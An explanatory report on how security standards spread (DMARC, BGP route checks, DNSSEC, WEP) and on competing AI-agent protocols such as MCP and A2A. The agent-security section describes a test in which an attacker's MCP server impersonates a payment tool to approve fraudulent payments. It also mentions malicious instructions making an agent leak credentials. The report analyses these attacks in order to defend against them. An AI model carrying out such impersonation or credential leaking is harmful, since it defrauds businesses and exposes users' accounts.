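Suppose a shop sends 6,000 newsletters a day to Gmail users and earns two cents from each, or $120 a day. If Gmail starts rejecting mail from senders who haven't set up the checks, spending $1,000 to set them up pays for itself in under nine days. Before that rule, the spending mostly protected strangers from forged mail. The shop doesn't have to wait for other senders to set up the checks, because Gmail is already checking.

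Other providers followed. Microsoft began enforcing similar requirements on Outlook.com in May 2025, at first by moving noncompliant messages to the junk folder. The French provider La Poste warned senders that from September 2025 mail without SPF, DKIM and DMARC would reach the spam folder "at best", according to Spam Resource's *La Poste* (2025). Twilio's *Inbox provider authentication requirements* lists Apple among the providers that require DMARC above 5,000 messages a day. The rules are similar enough that senders can meet most of them with one setup. If Google had required DMARC and Microsoft Sender ID, the mandates would have revived the old contest between standards.

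### Did the rules work?

Google reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Google credited an earlier, simpler rule with a 75% reduction. That rule, introduced in 2022, required some form of authentication. If both percentages measure the same thing, less than a tenth of the original unauthenticated mail remained.

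A drop in unauthenticated mail makes the remaining forgeries easier to filter, because providers can treat unauthenticated messages more strictly when most honest senders authenticate. Fraud may not fall by as much, since criminals can authenticate their own domains.

The effect on DMARC adoption is harder to measure. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million more domains with DMARC between February and December 2024, more than twice the rate of a year earlier. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* found valid DMARC records on 29.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. Both companies sell DMARC services.

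However, adoption was already growing before the rules. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280 million domains, probably done before the February deadline, that found about 30% more DMARC adoption than a year earlier. Growth of 30% a year would have taken the popular domains from 29.1% to 49% in two years, slightly more than they reached. But adoption in the larger scan started at about one domain in twenty, and fast percentage growth is easier from such a low level. Red Sift's comparison with its own 2023 figures is better evidence that the rules sped up adoption.

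Domain owners who set their DMARC policy to "none" are not asking receivers to block forged email. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) measured how many of the million most popular domains have a stricter policy. The Internet Society scanned about 99,300 domains a month later, and Länge and colleagues tracked the top 100,000 through most of 2025.

| Measurement | Domains with DMARC | Share of those that enforce a policy | Share of all domains that enforce |
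|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025, top 100,000 | 55.0% | 47% | 26% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026, top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 44% | 23% |
| Berezin, July 2026, top million | about 46% | 46.9% | about 22% |
| Internet Society, August 2026, 99,300 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37% |

The counts vary partly because the definitions differ. Länge and colleagues count a domain as unprotected if its policy has a gap for subdomains, because a criminal could invent one. Berezin counts only policies that apply to every message. On any of these counts, most popular domains have no policy requesting that receivers quarantine or reject messages that forge the domain's name, and many of these domains do have a DMARC record.

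Many owners seem to have done only what the providers required. Berezin found that about 91,000 domains, a fifth of those with DMARC, publish a record with a policy of "none" and no address for reports. A policy of "none" is a sensible first step if the owner reads the reports, finds forgotten services that send genuine mail, and then tightens the policy, but without reports the owner learns nothing from it. Even among the 19,625 domains that Länge and colleagues found collecting reports under a policy of "none" in April 2025, only about 11% had moved to a policy that consistently quarantined or rejected forged mail eight months later.

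A stricter 2017 directive required US federal agencies to reach the "reject" policy within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that their DMARC adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a government can give its own agencies orders that Google can't give private companies. But the bulk-sender rules didn't require enforcement, so there was little reason to expect them to produce much of it.

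### Signed routes and the simpler origin check

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced a route to some of YouTube's addresses to block the site within Pakistan. The announcement spread to networks abroad, which accepted it, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

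Two designs to prevent this were already competing. Researchers at the contractor BBN described Secure BGP (S-BGP) in 2000. It required each network to sign a route before passing it on, so the receiver could verify every step. Engineers at Cisco proposed Secure Origin BGP (soBGP) a few years later. It used signed certificates to show who could announce an address and which networks were connected, so a router could judge whether a path was plausible without needing a signature from every network along it. IETF participants argued for years over how much of the path a standard had to verify.

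The IETF eventually split the problem in two. It had standardized the first part, origin validation, by early 2013. The owner of a set of addresses registers a signed statement of which network may announce them, and other networks can then reject an announcement from anyone else. The second part, checking the full path, came with BGPsec, a successor to S-BGP that became a proposed standard in September 2017.

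Hardly any network uses BGPsec. A network that doesn't support it passes routes on without the signatures, so the check works only if every network along the path takes part. If a random 20% of networks support BGPsec, all the networks on a four-network route will support it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). At 50% support, the figure is about 6%. The signatures also give routers a lot more work. A network that still accepts unsigned routes remains open to forged ones, much as a shop that adopted SET was still exposed through its web form.

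Origin validation needs only two participants, the address owner who registers and a network that filters. With 20% of owners and 20% of receiving networks taking part at random, it would work in 4% of cases, 25 times as many as BGPsec. In practice the share is higher, because a few very large carriers handle much of the world's traffic. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from its peers in 2019, and other large carriers followed. When a carrier filters out a false route, the smaller networks that depend on it get some protection without doing anything.

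In May 2024, the share of IPv4 routes (the older and still most common type of internet address) with a valid registration passed 50%, according to NIST's public monitor. A registration protects a route only where networks filter out invalid ones, and it doesn't stop an attacker who forges a path that ends at the right owner. BGPsec was meant to prevent such forgeries. Since about 2018, engineers have been working on a lighter path check called ASPA, in which networks publish lists of their providers. Its arrival may have given some operators another reason not to adopt BGPsec, but BGPsec's cost and its need for every network along a path to take part would probably have put most of them off anyway.

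The old contest between S-BGP and soBGP can explain part of the wait before 2013, but not why only one of the two later standards spread, since both came from the same IETF working group and use the same registry of address owners.

### DNSSEC and the Dutch discount

When a bookkeeper types in the address of the restaurant's bank, the computer looks up the site's location in the DNS. A forged answer could send the bookkeeper to a copy of the bank's site. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the domain owner sign the answers, and the server that looks them up can check the signature. This is another feature that works only if both sides, here the domain owner and the server's operator, adopt it.

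The IETF published the first version of DNSSEC in 1997, but the operators of the DNS didn't sign its top level, the root, until July 2010. No other design had comparable backing in those 13 years. Part of the delay came from DNSSEC's own design. The early version made it impractical for a large registry such as .com to keep up with its customers' changing keys. A 2005 redesign fixed that but allowed outsiders to list every name in a signed domain. Some registries found this unacceptable, and a further change in 2008 addressed their objection.

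Signing the root removed a major obstacle, but most domain owners still had little to gain from DNSSEC. A mistake in the signatures can take a website offline, and the encryption that browsers already use would catch many fake copies of a bank's site. In 2024, only about 4% of .com domains used DNSSEC, compared with about 60% of the Netherlands' .nl domains. Since 2012, the Dutch registry had given companies that sell domain names a discount for signing them, and those companies could switch on DNSSEC for thousands of customers at once. The two markets differ in other ways, but they had the same standard and neither had a competing one.

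In a 2026 survey of a few hundred US domains, PowerDMARC found DMARC on 95.8% and DNSSEC on 18.0%. The exact figures don't mean much because the sample is small and PowerDMARC sells DMARC products. A gap of that size is still plausible, since Gmail will reject a newsletter that lacks authentication and no large company imposes a similar penalty on websites without DNSSEC.

### WEP: everyone agreed on a broken design

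Wi-Fi had the opposite problem, a shared encryption method that was not secure. Its first standard, which the IEEE published in 1997, included only one method, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). Manufacturers adopted it, so a laptop from one company could exchange encrypted data with an access point from another.

WEP combines each packet of data with a stream of random-looking bits. It generates the stream from the network's secret key and a 24-bit number that it sends unencrypted. Two packets with the same number get the same stream, S. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets can cancel it out:

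(P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the original packets and ⊕ compares them bit by bit. If the eavesdropper knows or can guess one packet, the other follows.

There are only 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, such numbers. If a device picks them at random, it has an even chance of repeating one after roughly 4,800 packets. An early Wi-Fi network sending full-size packets at its top speed of 11 megabits a second would reach that point in about five seconds and run out of new numbers in five hours.

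In 2001, the cryptographers Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir described a more serious attack, which recovered WEP's secret key itself from enough intercepted traffic. By 2007, researchers could recover the key in under a minute. Intruders stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards from the retailer TJX after getting in through store networks that used WEP.

While the IEEE was still working on a replacement, the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry consortium that certifies products, took the parts of the draft that could run on existing equipment and announced them as Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) in October 2002. WPA mixes a fresh key for every packet, has a better check for altered data, and replaces the 24-bit number with a 48-bit counter, which the same network would take nearly 10,000 years to use up. Many owners could install it as a software update. The IEEE finished the full standard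 in June 2004, and products that used it carried the name WPA2.

Both devices in a connection still had to support WPA. The original Nintendo DS, a handheld games console from 2004, supported only WEP, so a family that wanted to play online had to keep WEP on at least one network. The common standard had spread WEP's flaw to everybody's equipment, but it also allowed one repair to fix nearly all of it. A single certification body made that repair much quicker to organize than it would have been among rival groups.

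There is no strong reason to think a competing standard would have exposed the weakness in WEP sooner. Outside cryptographers would probably have caught the designers' mistakes in a review, but a rival standard designed the same way could have had similar ones.

### Agreement, incentives and design

DMARC, BGPsec and DNSSEC all went years with little use and no comparable rival, so a ten-year wait isn't by itself evidence of a standards war. MARID is a fair example of a dispute that delayed a formal standard, and the delay was longer than the months Simcoe found for a typical IETF document. But SPF spread during the dispute, and DMARC still saw little adoption for years after it ended.

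These comparisons could understate the harm that rival standards do. Companies tend to fight over standards they expect to matter commercially, and they might have adopted those quickly if they had agreed on one. Few companies were eager to sell BGPsec, so its slow start is an imperfect guide to how a popular product with a single standard would have fared.

The evidence on incentives is stronger, because in several cases the incentives changed while the standard stayed the same. Dutch registrars signed domains when it saved them money. Bulk senders published DMARC records when Gmail might otherwise refuse their mail, and then mostly did no more than Gmail required. If a company set a similar rule for AI agents, the rule's wording would also matter as much as the company's market power.

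A standard's design affected both how much its adopters gained and how much they risked. Origin validation offers less protection than BGPsec in theory, but it has prevented far more false routes because it can work with only two willing networks. Adoption alone is not enough to judge a standard. WEP was more widely adopted than any other standard in this section, but it left its users believing they had a protection that an eavesdropper could remove in a minute.

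## Agent protocols in 2026: where they agree and where they compete

MCP and A2A, the two best-known agent protocols, do different jobs and belong to the same foundation. IBM launched a rival to A2A but merged it into A2A less than five months after A2A appeared. As of December 2026, the remaining contests are over newer functions: how agents find suppliers, how they check out and pay, and how a business confirms that a customer sent an agent.

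### One fish order, message by message

Suppose the restaurant needs 200 kg of cod by Friday. Its agent uses MCP to check the stockroom and A2A to deal with the wholesaler.

| Step | Protocol | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant's agent checks its stock | MCP | The name of a tool and its input ("cod"). The reply is a number |
| It looks up the wholesaler's agent | A2A | An Agent Card with the agent's skills, web addresses, protocol versions and accepted ways to log in |
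| It asks for 200 kg of cod | A2A | A message with one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data |
| The wholesaler's agent starts work | A2A | A task number and the state "working" |
| It has only 150 kg and offers haddock for the rest | A2A | The same task number and the state "input required" |
| It sends a quote | A2A | A document with the price, and the state "completed" |

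According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), a task can also pause in the state "authorization required". The restaurant's agent then has to get the missing credential outside A2A. MCP restricts credentials differently, by tying each access token to one server and forbidding that server to pass the token on.

In the Chinese trade press article *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (CBINEWS, 2026), the security executive Kevin Paige compares MCP and A2A to dial tones. MCP connects agents to tools and A2A connects them to each other, but neither determines who is allowed to make the call. The wholesaler can't tell from anything in the table how much the restaurant's agent may spend, which A2A leaves to extensions.

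### How IBM's protocol merged into A2A

IBM Research launched its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025 and donated it later that month to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google announced A2A on 9 April. Both protocols let agents from different makers exchange work, so for a few months two standards served the same purpose.

The contest ended on 29 August 2025, when Blair and Segal (2025) announced the merger in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*. Blair had overseen IBM's protocol, and Segal had co-led the early development of A2A at Google. IBM wound down its protocol and began contributing the technology to A2A. Developers using IBM's framework got an adapter that made their agents work with A2A. Blair joined A2A's technical steering committee, which also had members from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP.

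The war-of-attrition model may explain why this was so quick. IBM's protocol was only months old and had a small installed base, the adapter made switching easy, and the committee seat gave IBM a say in the winning standard. IBM therefore had little to lose by conceding. The published account comes from the two companies, though, and they would probably leave out any harder bargaining.

### One foundation for both protocols

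Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and gave up sole control of it on 9 December 2025, as Soria Parra (2025) announced in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*. The Agentic AI Foundation is a fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic founded it with OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

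A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A moved within the Linux Foundation, from its general portfolio to its specialist fund. Google had given up formal ownership of the protocol 14 months earlier.

Independent governance reassures companies that build on A2A that Google can't change the terms on its own. The American debit networks wanted independent governance from Visa and MasterCard but did not get it. Large companies still pay for the foundation. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding members at the $350,000 level: Anthropic, AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

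Membership in the Agentic AI Foundation doesn't stop companies from backing rival protocols. The payments company Stripe joined in May 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Stripe and OpenAI promote one shopping protocol, and Google promotes another. Neither was among the projects the foundation described as its stack in August.

### Which layers are settled

The main agent protocols cover six jobs, and rivals compete for only some of them.

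| Job | Main protocols and backers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching tools and data | MCP | Settled |
| Exchanging tasks | A2A | Largely settled, and complementary to MCP |
| Discovery | Agentic Resource Discovery (Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face), AGNTCY (Cisco), Agent Network Protocol | Contested |
| Shopping | Universal Commerce Protocol (Google, Shopify), Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI, Stripe) | Contested |
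| Proof that a customer authorized a payment | AP2 (Google, PayPal), Verifiable Intent (Mastercard) | AP2 complements Google's shopping protocol, but its relationship with the card networks' designs is less settled |
| Customer consent | Poppy (Sierra, Meta), PACT (Decagon, Instinct) | Contested, with signs of a merger |

Four protocols have used the initials "ACP", and they do at least three different jobs. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists IBM's protocol, OpenAI and Stripe's shopping protocol, and one that connects coding agents to programmers' editors. Cisco has also used the initials for an Agent Connect Protocol (Outshift by Cisco, *AGNTCY Internet of Agents is on GitHub*).

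#### Discovery

A2A specifies where the restaurant's agent can find the wholesaler's Agent Card once the agent knows the wholesaler's web domain. But A2A has no standard way to search for wholesalers the restaurant has never heard of.

Agentic Resource Discovery would work more like a web search engine. A business describes its agents and tools on its own website, search services index the descriptions, and an agent sends a query to one of those services, which can also refer it to others. The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes this design because most language models currently choose a tool by reading the descriptions of all the available ones, which becomes impractical when there are thousands. The specification was at version 0.91 in August 2026 and was still a proposal.

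The other projects overlap with it. AGNTCY, which Cisco started, covers discovery and identity. Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has its own identity and discovery system, and lets agents negotiate which protocol to use for the rest of the conversation. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) concluded in April that no single protocol had become the standard for discovery. Agent Community maintains its own discovery scheme, so it benefits if the question stays open, but another candidate, Agentic Resource Discovery, has appeared since then.

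The operator of a popular search service would have a lot of influence. If it listed three wholesalers first and the rest on page ten, the restaurant's agent would probably never contact the others. But the camps overlap. Cisco started AGNTCY, contributed to Agentic Resource Discovery and has a seat on A2A's steering committee.

#### Shopping and payment

The clearest rivals are two shopping protocols. OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Shopify and several retailers in January 2026.

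Under the first, a shop sends OpenAI a product feed and builds a connection that lets ChatGPT create, update and complete orders. ChatGPT shows the customer the checkout page. The shop receives a payment token from a company such as Stripe and remains the legal seller, according to the software vendor Solenya. Under UCP, the shop publishes a profile of what its systems can do, and the customer's agent uses it to run the checkout.

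A shop that supports only one of these protocols can't take orders through the other, so this meets the definition of a standards war. The split should still do much less damage than the one between vehicle radios, because a shop can run both protocols in software, just as card terminals recognize several debit identifiers. However, every change to the shop's checkout then has to work with both.

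UCP and AP2 can be used together. In Jones and Blount's restaurant example, UCP structures the order and AP2 adds proof that the customer authorized the purchase, all inside A2A messages. More than 60 payment and financial organizations supported AP2 by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Mastercard announced its own design, Verifiable Intent, in March.

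The newsletter writer hectormart argues in *The Protocol wars* that these payment protocols are contests over what counts as valid authorization and who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. The claim about authorization is convincing, because whoever defines the proof also decides what it has to contain. The claim about liability goes too far. With payment cards, the card networks' contracts rather than the chip determined who paid for counterfeits, and the networks changed those terms in 2015 without changing the chip.

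#### Customer consent

Two consent protocols appeared on 6 October 2026. Both address whether a customer has allowed an agent to use their account with a business, and what the agent may do there. One of them, Poppy, distinguishes read-only access from permission to also change the account.

The rivalry between PACT and Poppy may be brief. PACT has become an input to Poppy's working group "rather than a rival, at least on paper", according to *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* on poppy.md, an independent site that tracks Poppy. That resembles the merger of DomainKeys and Identified Internet Mail, two similar designs whose owners combined them before either had many users. But Poppy's first draft dates only from 9 October, and it lists payments as a possible extension, which could make Poppy a competitor to the shopping protocols.

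### Is there a Chinese camp?

For communication between agents, however, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's built-in assistant, and the agents inside apps. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Tencent's WeChat also uses A2A to let assistants from Huawei and other phone makers start messages and calls.

Chinese companies have also joined the foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) listed Alibaba as a member in August, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added Ant Group in October. Membership is weaker evidence than Huawei's decision, because members don't have to use the foundation's protocols and can also support domestic standards.

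A separate Chinese camp could still form in shopping and payments. The main backers of UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol are North American companies, and China has its own large payment networks. If that happened, A2A would carry messages in both markets, but the proof of payment inside those messages would differ.

### How much do people use them?

Partner lists show which companies want to be associated with a protocol. Usage is harder to measure, and most usage figures come from organizations that promote the protocols.

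MCP has the strongest adoption numbers. In December 2025, the project counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers. One company's automated tests can download the same kit many times a day, so downloads greatly overstate the number of users. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (Dubach) cites more than 18,000 servers in an unofficial directory, though a listed server may have no users.

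Tool calls are a better measure. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). On average, the number nearly doubled every month. We can't tell how large the total was without the January figure.

A2A's announcements that April and August included partners and examples, but not the number of tasks the protocol handled. It had more than 150 supporting organizations and 22,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) also listed built-in support in the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That makes A2A easy for their customers to adopt but doesn't show how many have.

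Rijo gave a less favorable figure in November, reporting that only 5 of 22 AI firms (23%) used A2A. Twenty-two firms are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%. The choice of firms also matters, since a cloud company that hosts other people's agents has much more use for A2A than a company with a single chatbot.

If 23% of firms used A2A and dealt with each other at random, both sides would have it in only about 5% of encounters. MCP depends less on adoption by other firms, because a company can connect its own agent to its own database and benefit immediately. MCP also reduces the number of integrations needed. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools takes 1,000 custom connections, while a shared protocol takes 110 pieces of software, one for each application and tool. These advantages could explain much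 of MCP's lead over A2A, even if the two protocols don't compete.

*Agentic AI Momentum Report* (Boysel, 2026) tracked code activity in 116 open-source projects, 30 of them protocols or other foundations for agents. A few projects accounted for most of the activity in that group, and a small number of contributors did much of the work. Projects in the group took just under five weeks on average to resolve a reported issue, longer than any other group compared. Boysel found healthier patterns at MCP and other projects hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, but the foundation published the report and uses it to recommend itself as a home for other projects.

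Edwards compared stars, downloads and code changes as of 19 November 2026 and found that the most heavily announced specifications often weren't the most widely used. His conclusion that agent communication has largely converged on A2A is compatible with Rijo's figure, because companies can agree on which protocol they would use even if most of them don't use one yet.

### Convergence or a land grab?

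The history of MCP and A2A supports the optimistic view. The two protocols do different jobs, their one direct rival gave way quickly, and competitors now maintain both under one foundation. Flanagan's finding that internet standards bodies duplicate less work than expected also supports this view. Branscombe compares the many newer protocols to a burst of evolutionary experiments, most of which will die off.

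She also notes that established software vendors have an obvious interest in defining how directories of agents work. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her there was "a land grab" by organizations trying to establish a position. This view fits discovery and shopping better than MCP or A2A. Companies gain little from owning the format of a task message, but a company that controls the search results or the checkout can influence which businesses get the sale.

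Both views can be right about different layers. By this report's definition, shopping is the only clear standards war, and it is less than a year old. Discovery could become one if search services don't share listings. If they refer agents to other services, as Agentic Resource Discovery allows, several can coexist, as web search engines do.

### Security weaknesses in four protocols

A protocol can win a standards contest and still be unsafe, as WEP was. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora. In Agora, agents write and share documents that set out how they will communicate. The paper checks the protocols for twelve weaknesses, four each in setting up, running and updating an agent.

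They rated the likelihood and the impact of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two. A score of 6 or 9 counted as high risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 1 or 2 as low. The ratings are expert judgments based on the protocols' designs, because there were too few real incidents to use instead.

| Stage | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Open registration makes impersonation easy | In the middle of the range | Agents declare their own identities | Lowest overall, because identities are cryptographic |
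| Running | High overall | Moderate | High overall | Mixed |
| Updating | High, partly because nothing forces old credentials to expire | Damage usually stays local | High, because old or forged documents can spread | Relatively lower |

No protocol was rated low-risk at every stage, and MCP, the most widely used, was rated riskier than A2A at all of them. Some of the ratings are out of date. The comparison treats A2A's Agent Cards as unsigned, but version 1.0 introduced signed cards in March 2026. Three of the seven researchers worked at Mastercard, which has its own design for agent payments.

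Anbiaee and colleagues also built a test of one MCP weakness. In it, a bank's assistant can reach two MCP servers, one run by an approved payment provider and one by an attacker. Both offer a tool called "payments.authorize_transaction". MCP doesn't require a cryptographic link between a tool and its provider, so the assistant's software has to choose by name and description. If it picks at random, half of the payment requests go to the attacker, whose tool can reply "approved" to all of them. The problem appears when a company connects both servers, even though each may work as its own specification requires.

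### When a gateway drops a spending limit

Similar problems arise between protocols, and even between versions of the same protocol. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains that version 1.0 renamed every task state, changing "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", for example. An old program that doesn't recognize the new name for "canceled" might treat a canceled task as still running. The software kits include a compatibility mode to prevent this, but the JavaScript kit for version 1.0 came out four months after the specification.

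Many companies will need to translate between systems. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported on a survey in which the median company ran three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because companies didn't want to trust a single vendor. In the same survey, 21% couldn't stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. A limit that the supplier also checks is more important when the company using the agent can't stop it.

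Suppose the restaurant's owner lets the agent spend up to $4,000 on cod. The agent sends its order by A2A, with the limit in a payment extension. The wholesaler doesn't use A2A but has an ordering tool that works through MCP, so a gateway converts the order. MCP lets the builder of each tool choose its inputs, and this tool has only three, none of them for a spending limit.

| What the restaurant sends | Value | Where the gateway puts it |
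|---|---|---|
| Product | Cod | "item" |
| Quantity | 200 kg | "quantity" |
| Delivery | Friday | "date" |
| Spending limit | $4,000 | Nowhere |

When the agent asked, cod cost $18 a kilogram, so the order would have come to $3,600. By the time the wholesaler fills it, the price has risen to $24 and the bill is $4,800, which is $800 over the limit. Neither system reports an error, because the order is valid in both protocols. The wholesaler never saw a limit, and the restaurant's agent receives a normal confirmation.

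Marking the payment extension as required might not help, because only the gateway has to support it here. The gateway can read the limit and accept the order even though the ordering tool behind it can't use the limit.

A safer gateway would refuse any order with a limit it couldn't pass on. That protects the restaurant but loses the wholesaler a sale, so whoever pays for the gateway may prefer a more lenient one. The gateway could also enforce the limit itself by getting a fixed price before ordering. This works for a single purchase, but if the $4,000 limit is weekly, the gateway would also need to keep a running total. Otherwise, it would allow two $2,500 orders that together exceed the limit by $1,000. That total would still exclude anything the agent bought through another gateway.

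The gateway could also pass on the customer's signed authorization unchanged, alongside the translated order. Rewriting the authorization would invalidate the signature, just as editing an email makes its DKIM check fail. But the wholesaler's tool needs a field for the signed document and software that can read it, so the wholesaler still has to support the restaurant's standard.

The risk of losing a limit grows with the number of gateways. If each gateway independently preserves a limit 90% of the time, the limit passes through three gateways intact about 73% of the time (0.9³).

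## Competing ways to identify an agent and whom it acts for

Even if every gateway passes on a spending limit intact, the limit is of little use if the company receiving it can't tell who set it. Several designs now let a business check which agent is calling. Checking that a particular person authorized the agent is harder, and no design in wide use does it reliably once a request has passed through two companies. So far, unsolved technical problems and weak incentives seem to explain this better than rivalry between the groups backing different designs.

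### One trip, two agents and a bank

Suppose a traveler asks agent A to book a flight for no more than $900. A finds one for $840 and hands the payment to agent B, which another company runs. B then asks the traveler's bank for the money. Before paying, the bank would like to know:

- which software is calling (agent B)
- who operates it (a payment company)
- for whom it acts (the traveler)
- what it may do (pay up to $900 for this trip, once)

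One answer doesn't imply the others. A reputable company can run B and still lack permission for this payment, and a thief can run an exact copy of B's software. "Which software" can also mean either the program or one running copy of it. If the payment company runs 10,000 copies of B and a hacker takes over one, the bank would want to reject that copy and keep serving the rest. Flanagan reports that two working groups discussed this distinction at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, because existing identifiers haven't always separated the two.

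Some businesses don't need all four answers. An airline website facing a flood of automated requests may only need to know who operates the agents. Someone deciding who should bear the loss from a wrong purchase will probably need all four.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth mainly identifies the operator. An IETF working group is developing it so that automated programs can prove to websites who they are. It works much like DKIM for email. B signs each request, and the bank checks the signature with a public key from the operator's web domain. The bank then knows that the request came from someone who holds the operator's key, but it learns nothing about the traveler. A's signature doesn't help either, because A signed its request to B, not B's request to the bank.

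Edwards found that Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare promotes, had more downloads than the other identity efforts. Its narrow purpose may partly explain this. A website and an agent's operator can use it without involving anyone else, and both benefit immediately because the site can let known agents past its bot defenses.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. A Visa-approved agent signs its request to a merchant. The signed request includes an expiry time, a single-use number, and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also attach payment information and details that help the merchant recognize the customer.

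Visa designed these checks for merchants. If the bank ran them, it would learn that Visa had approved B and that B was trying to pay. B's signature on the traveler's details would show only that B had supplied them. To show that the traveler agreed to the payment, B would also need a signature from the traveler or from someone the bank trusts to confirm that agreement.

### What happens to an OAuth token

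OAuth is the system behind many "connect your account" buttons. The traveler logs in at the bank and approves the app's request for access, and the bank's authorization server issues an access token. The app sends this token with each later request and never sees the traveler's password. This works well if A contacts the bank directly, but here B contacts the bank, so what the bank learns depends on what B sends.

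*Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) compares the options for gateways between agents and tools. The table shows how these options apply to the trip.

| What B sends | Whom the bank sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| B's own token | B | The traveler has disappeared |
| A's token, unchanged | The traveler and perhaps A | B is using a token meant for someone else |
| B's own token and a note naming the traveler | B, and a claim about the traveler | The bank may have no way to check the note |
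| A new token in the traveler's name | The traveler | B has disappeared |
| A new token that names the traveler and B | Both | Somebody the bank trusts has to issue it |

B's own token is the easiest option to set up, but B may have access to thousands of accounts, and nothing in the request limits it to this traveler's. Trent gives the example of an agent that can export 50,000 customer records only because the account it uses has permission to do so.

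He recommends the option in the last row. The 2020 OAuth standard for exchanging tokens supports it and can also list earlier agents in the chain. Under that standard, however, the bank must base its decision on the traveler and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as background information. The bank could see that A was involved, but A's name in the token wouldn't show what limits the traveler had set for A.

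### AIMS: using the standards that exist

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a plan for combining existing standards. It treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that needs its own identity. Each agent gets one identifier and short-lived credentials. The language model inside the agent must never have access to the credentials, because a malicious instruction could cause it to reveal them. An access token names the agent in one field and the person it acts for in another.

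A token that works at the payment company is no use at the bank, which has its own authorization server. AIMS therefore uses two exchanges:

1. B takes its current token to its own authorization server and receives a signed grant for the bank's server.
2. B presents the grant to the bank's server and receives a token that works at the bank.

The bank can now identify both B and the traveler, provided it trusts the server that signed the grant. That trust is reasonable for a company whose employees use many online services through one login, but a bank has less reason to accept a payment company's word that a customer agreed to something.

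AIMS also uses transaction tokens, which fix details such as the amount. If someone inside the payment company changed $840 to $8,400, the token would no longer match the payment. But Kasselman and colleagues leave open how to turn "book me a flight for under $900" into specific permissions. They also say more work may be needed on asking a person for approval partway through a task.

### Two proposals called AAuth

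Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them.

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) covers customers who reach a company's agent by phone or text message and so can't log in through a browser. The agent asks for personal details, such as a name, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number, and sends them to an authorization server, which issues a token for that customer only.

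The proposal mainly addresses the risk that the language model gets a detail wrong and opens another customer's account. It relies on most wrong combinations of details matching no customer. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers named John Smith, with birth dates spread evenly over 70 years. If the model gets one man's birth date wrong, the chance that another John Smith has that date and the same last four digits is about 4 in a million (1,000 ÷ (25,550 × 10,000)). A thief who already has the right details would still get through. The proposal could help the bank work out which customer had phoned A, but it doesn't explain how A could pass authority to B.

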